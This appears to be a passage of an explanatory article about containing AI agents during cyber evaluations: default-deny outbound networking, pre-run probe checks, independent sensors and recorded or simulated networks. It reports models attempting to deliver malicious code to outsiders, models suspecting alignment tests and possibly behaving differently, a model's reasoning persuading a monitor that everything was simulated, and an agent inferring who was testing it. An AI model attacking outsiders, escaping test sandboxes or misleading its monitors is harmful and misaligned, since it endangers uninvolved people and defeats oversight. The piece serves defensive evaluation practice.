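Telling a model something false about the boundary can be worse than telling it nothing. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was no internet, so a model that found a real website had reason to treat the site as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if the network turns out to be open.

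Better models may not solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to complete its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they may behave differently when they don't suspect one. In Anthropic's own recreation of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The two tests measured different actions, but the gap is large enough that neither result is a safe guide to how these models would behave in another situation.

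A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the package incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its live blocking monitors did catch the behavior. A network rule checks only a connection's destination, so the model's reasoning can't affect whether the connection is blocked.

### Default-deny outbound networking

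Under default-deny outbound networking, a machine can connect only to destinations on an allow-list. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to permit only the interface to the model by default, and to keep the keys for that interface outside the test environment. Like the rule against the LiteLLM malware, the filter that enforces the allow-list has to run outside the machines it restricts.

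Anthropic also requires testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation. A check could work like this, with a harmless server on the internet as the probe:

```
before each run:
    from a machine outside the test network:
        if the probe server does not answer:
            do not start            # the next check would prove nothing
    from every machine the agent might control:
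        if the probe server answers:
            raise an alarm and do not start

during the run, at a sensor outside the test network:
    if traffic goes to a destination not on the list:
        stop the run and alert a person
```

The first step matters because a connection also fails when the probe server is down, which would make an open network look closed. The check has to cover every machine, including the targets, because the agent's job is to break into them. In Anthropic's incidents, the open connection was on machines that Claude reached during the test, so checking only the machine where the agent started could have missed it.

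The sensor needs to be separate from the filter that blocks agents from getting out. If somebody forgets to install the filter, its log will be empty, just as it would be if no agent had tried to get out.

These checks add little time to a test. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a one-minute check would have lengthened the shortest by less than 0.2%. If the filter breaks during a run, it should fail closed. The tester would lose a few hours of work, but failing open could let the agent attack people who know nothing about the test.

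An allow-list can still be too broad. The British institute wanted its agents to download tools, but allowing GitHub for this purpose would also have let through the attack on the maintainer, which took place there. Testers can prevent this by copying the necessary tools to a server inside the test network, or by allowing downloads but blocking logins and uploads.

Anthropic admits that before the incidents it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused outside tests of unreleased models and has resumed them under new rules. Testers must confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision,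 without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Of these measures, the escape test is the most likely to find a flaw in a permitted exit, like the one in OpenAI's environment.

### The cost in realism

Irregular argues that a test without internet access can understate what an attacker could do with a model, since real attackers use the internet. If a developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, any resulting harm falls on the public.

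A recorded network meets part of the need. The tester saves copies of the web pages, manuals and software that an attacker would probably look up, and a server inside the test network plays them back. This works well for reading and downloading, but the server can't answer a request that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't react when the agent tries to change something.

In the British follow-up experiments, a language model simulated the network by writing plausible replies to whatever the agent tried, so the researchers could watch an entire attack on an invented maintainer without involving a real one. However, the agent may notice the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this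 reason.

An agent can work out that it is being tested even on a closed network. In an earlier experiment, UK AISI blocked all of an agent's outside access except to language models, but the agent still worked out the names of the institute and the person running the experiment, partly from names in network settings and security certificates. Testers who want natural behavior therefore have to remove such traces as well as block outside access.

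Some questions will still require testing on the live internet. The British institute now requires its staff to justify that access for each cyber test instead of granting it by default, and is building monitoring that can block an action during the test. For unreleased models, Anthropic will first work with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.
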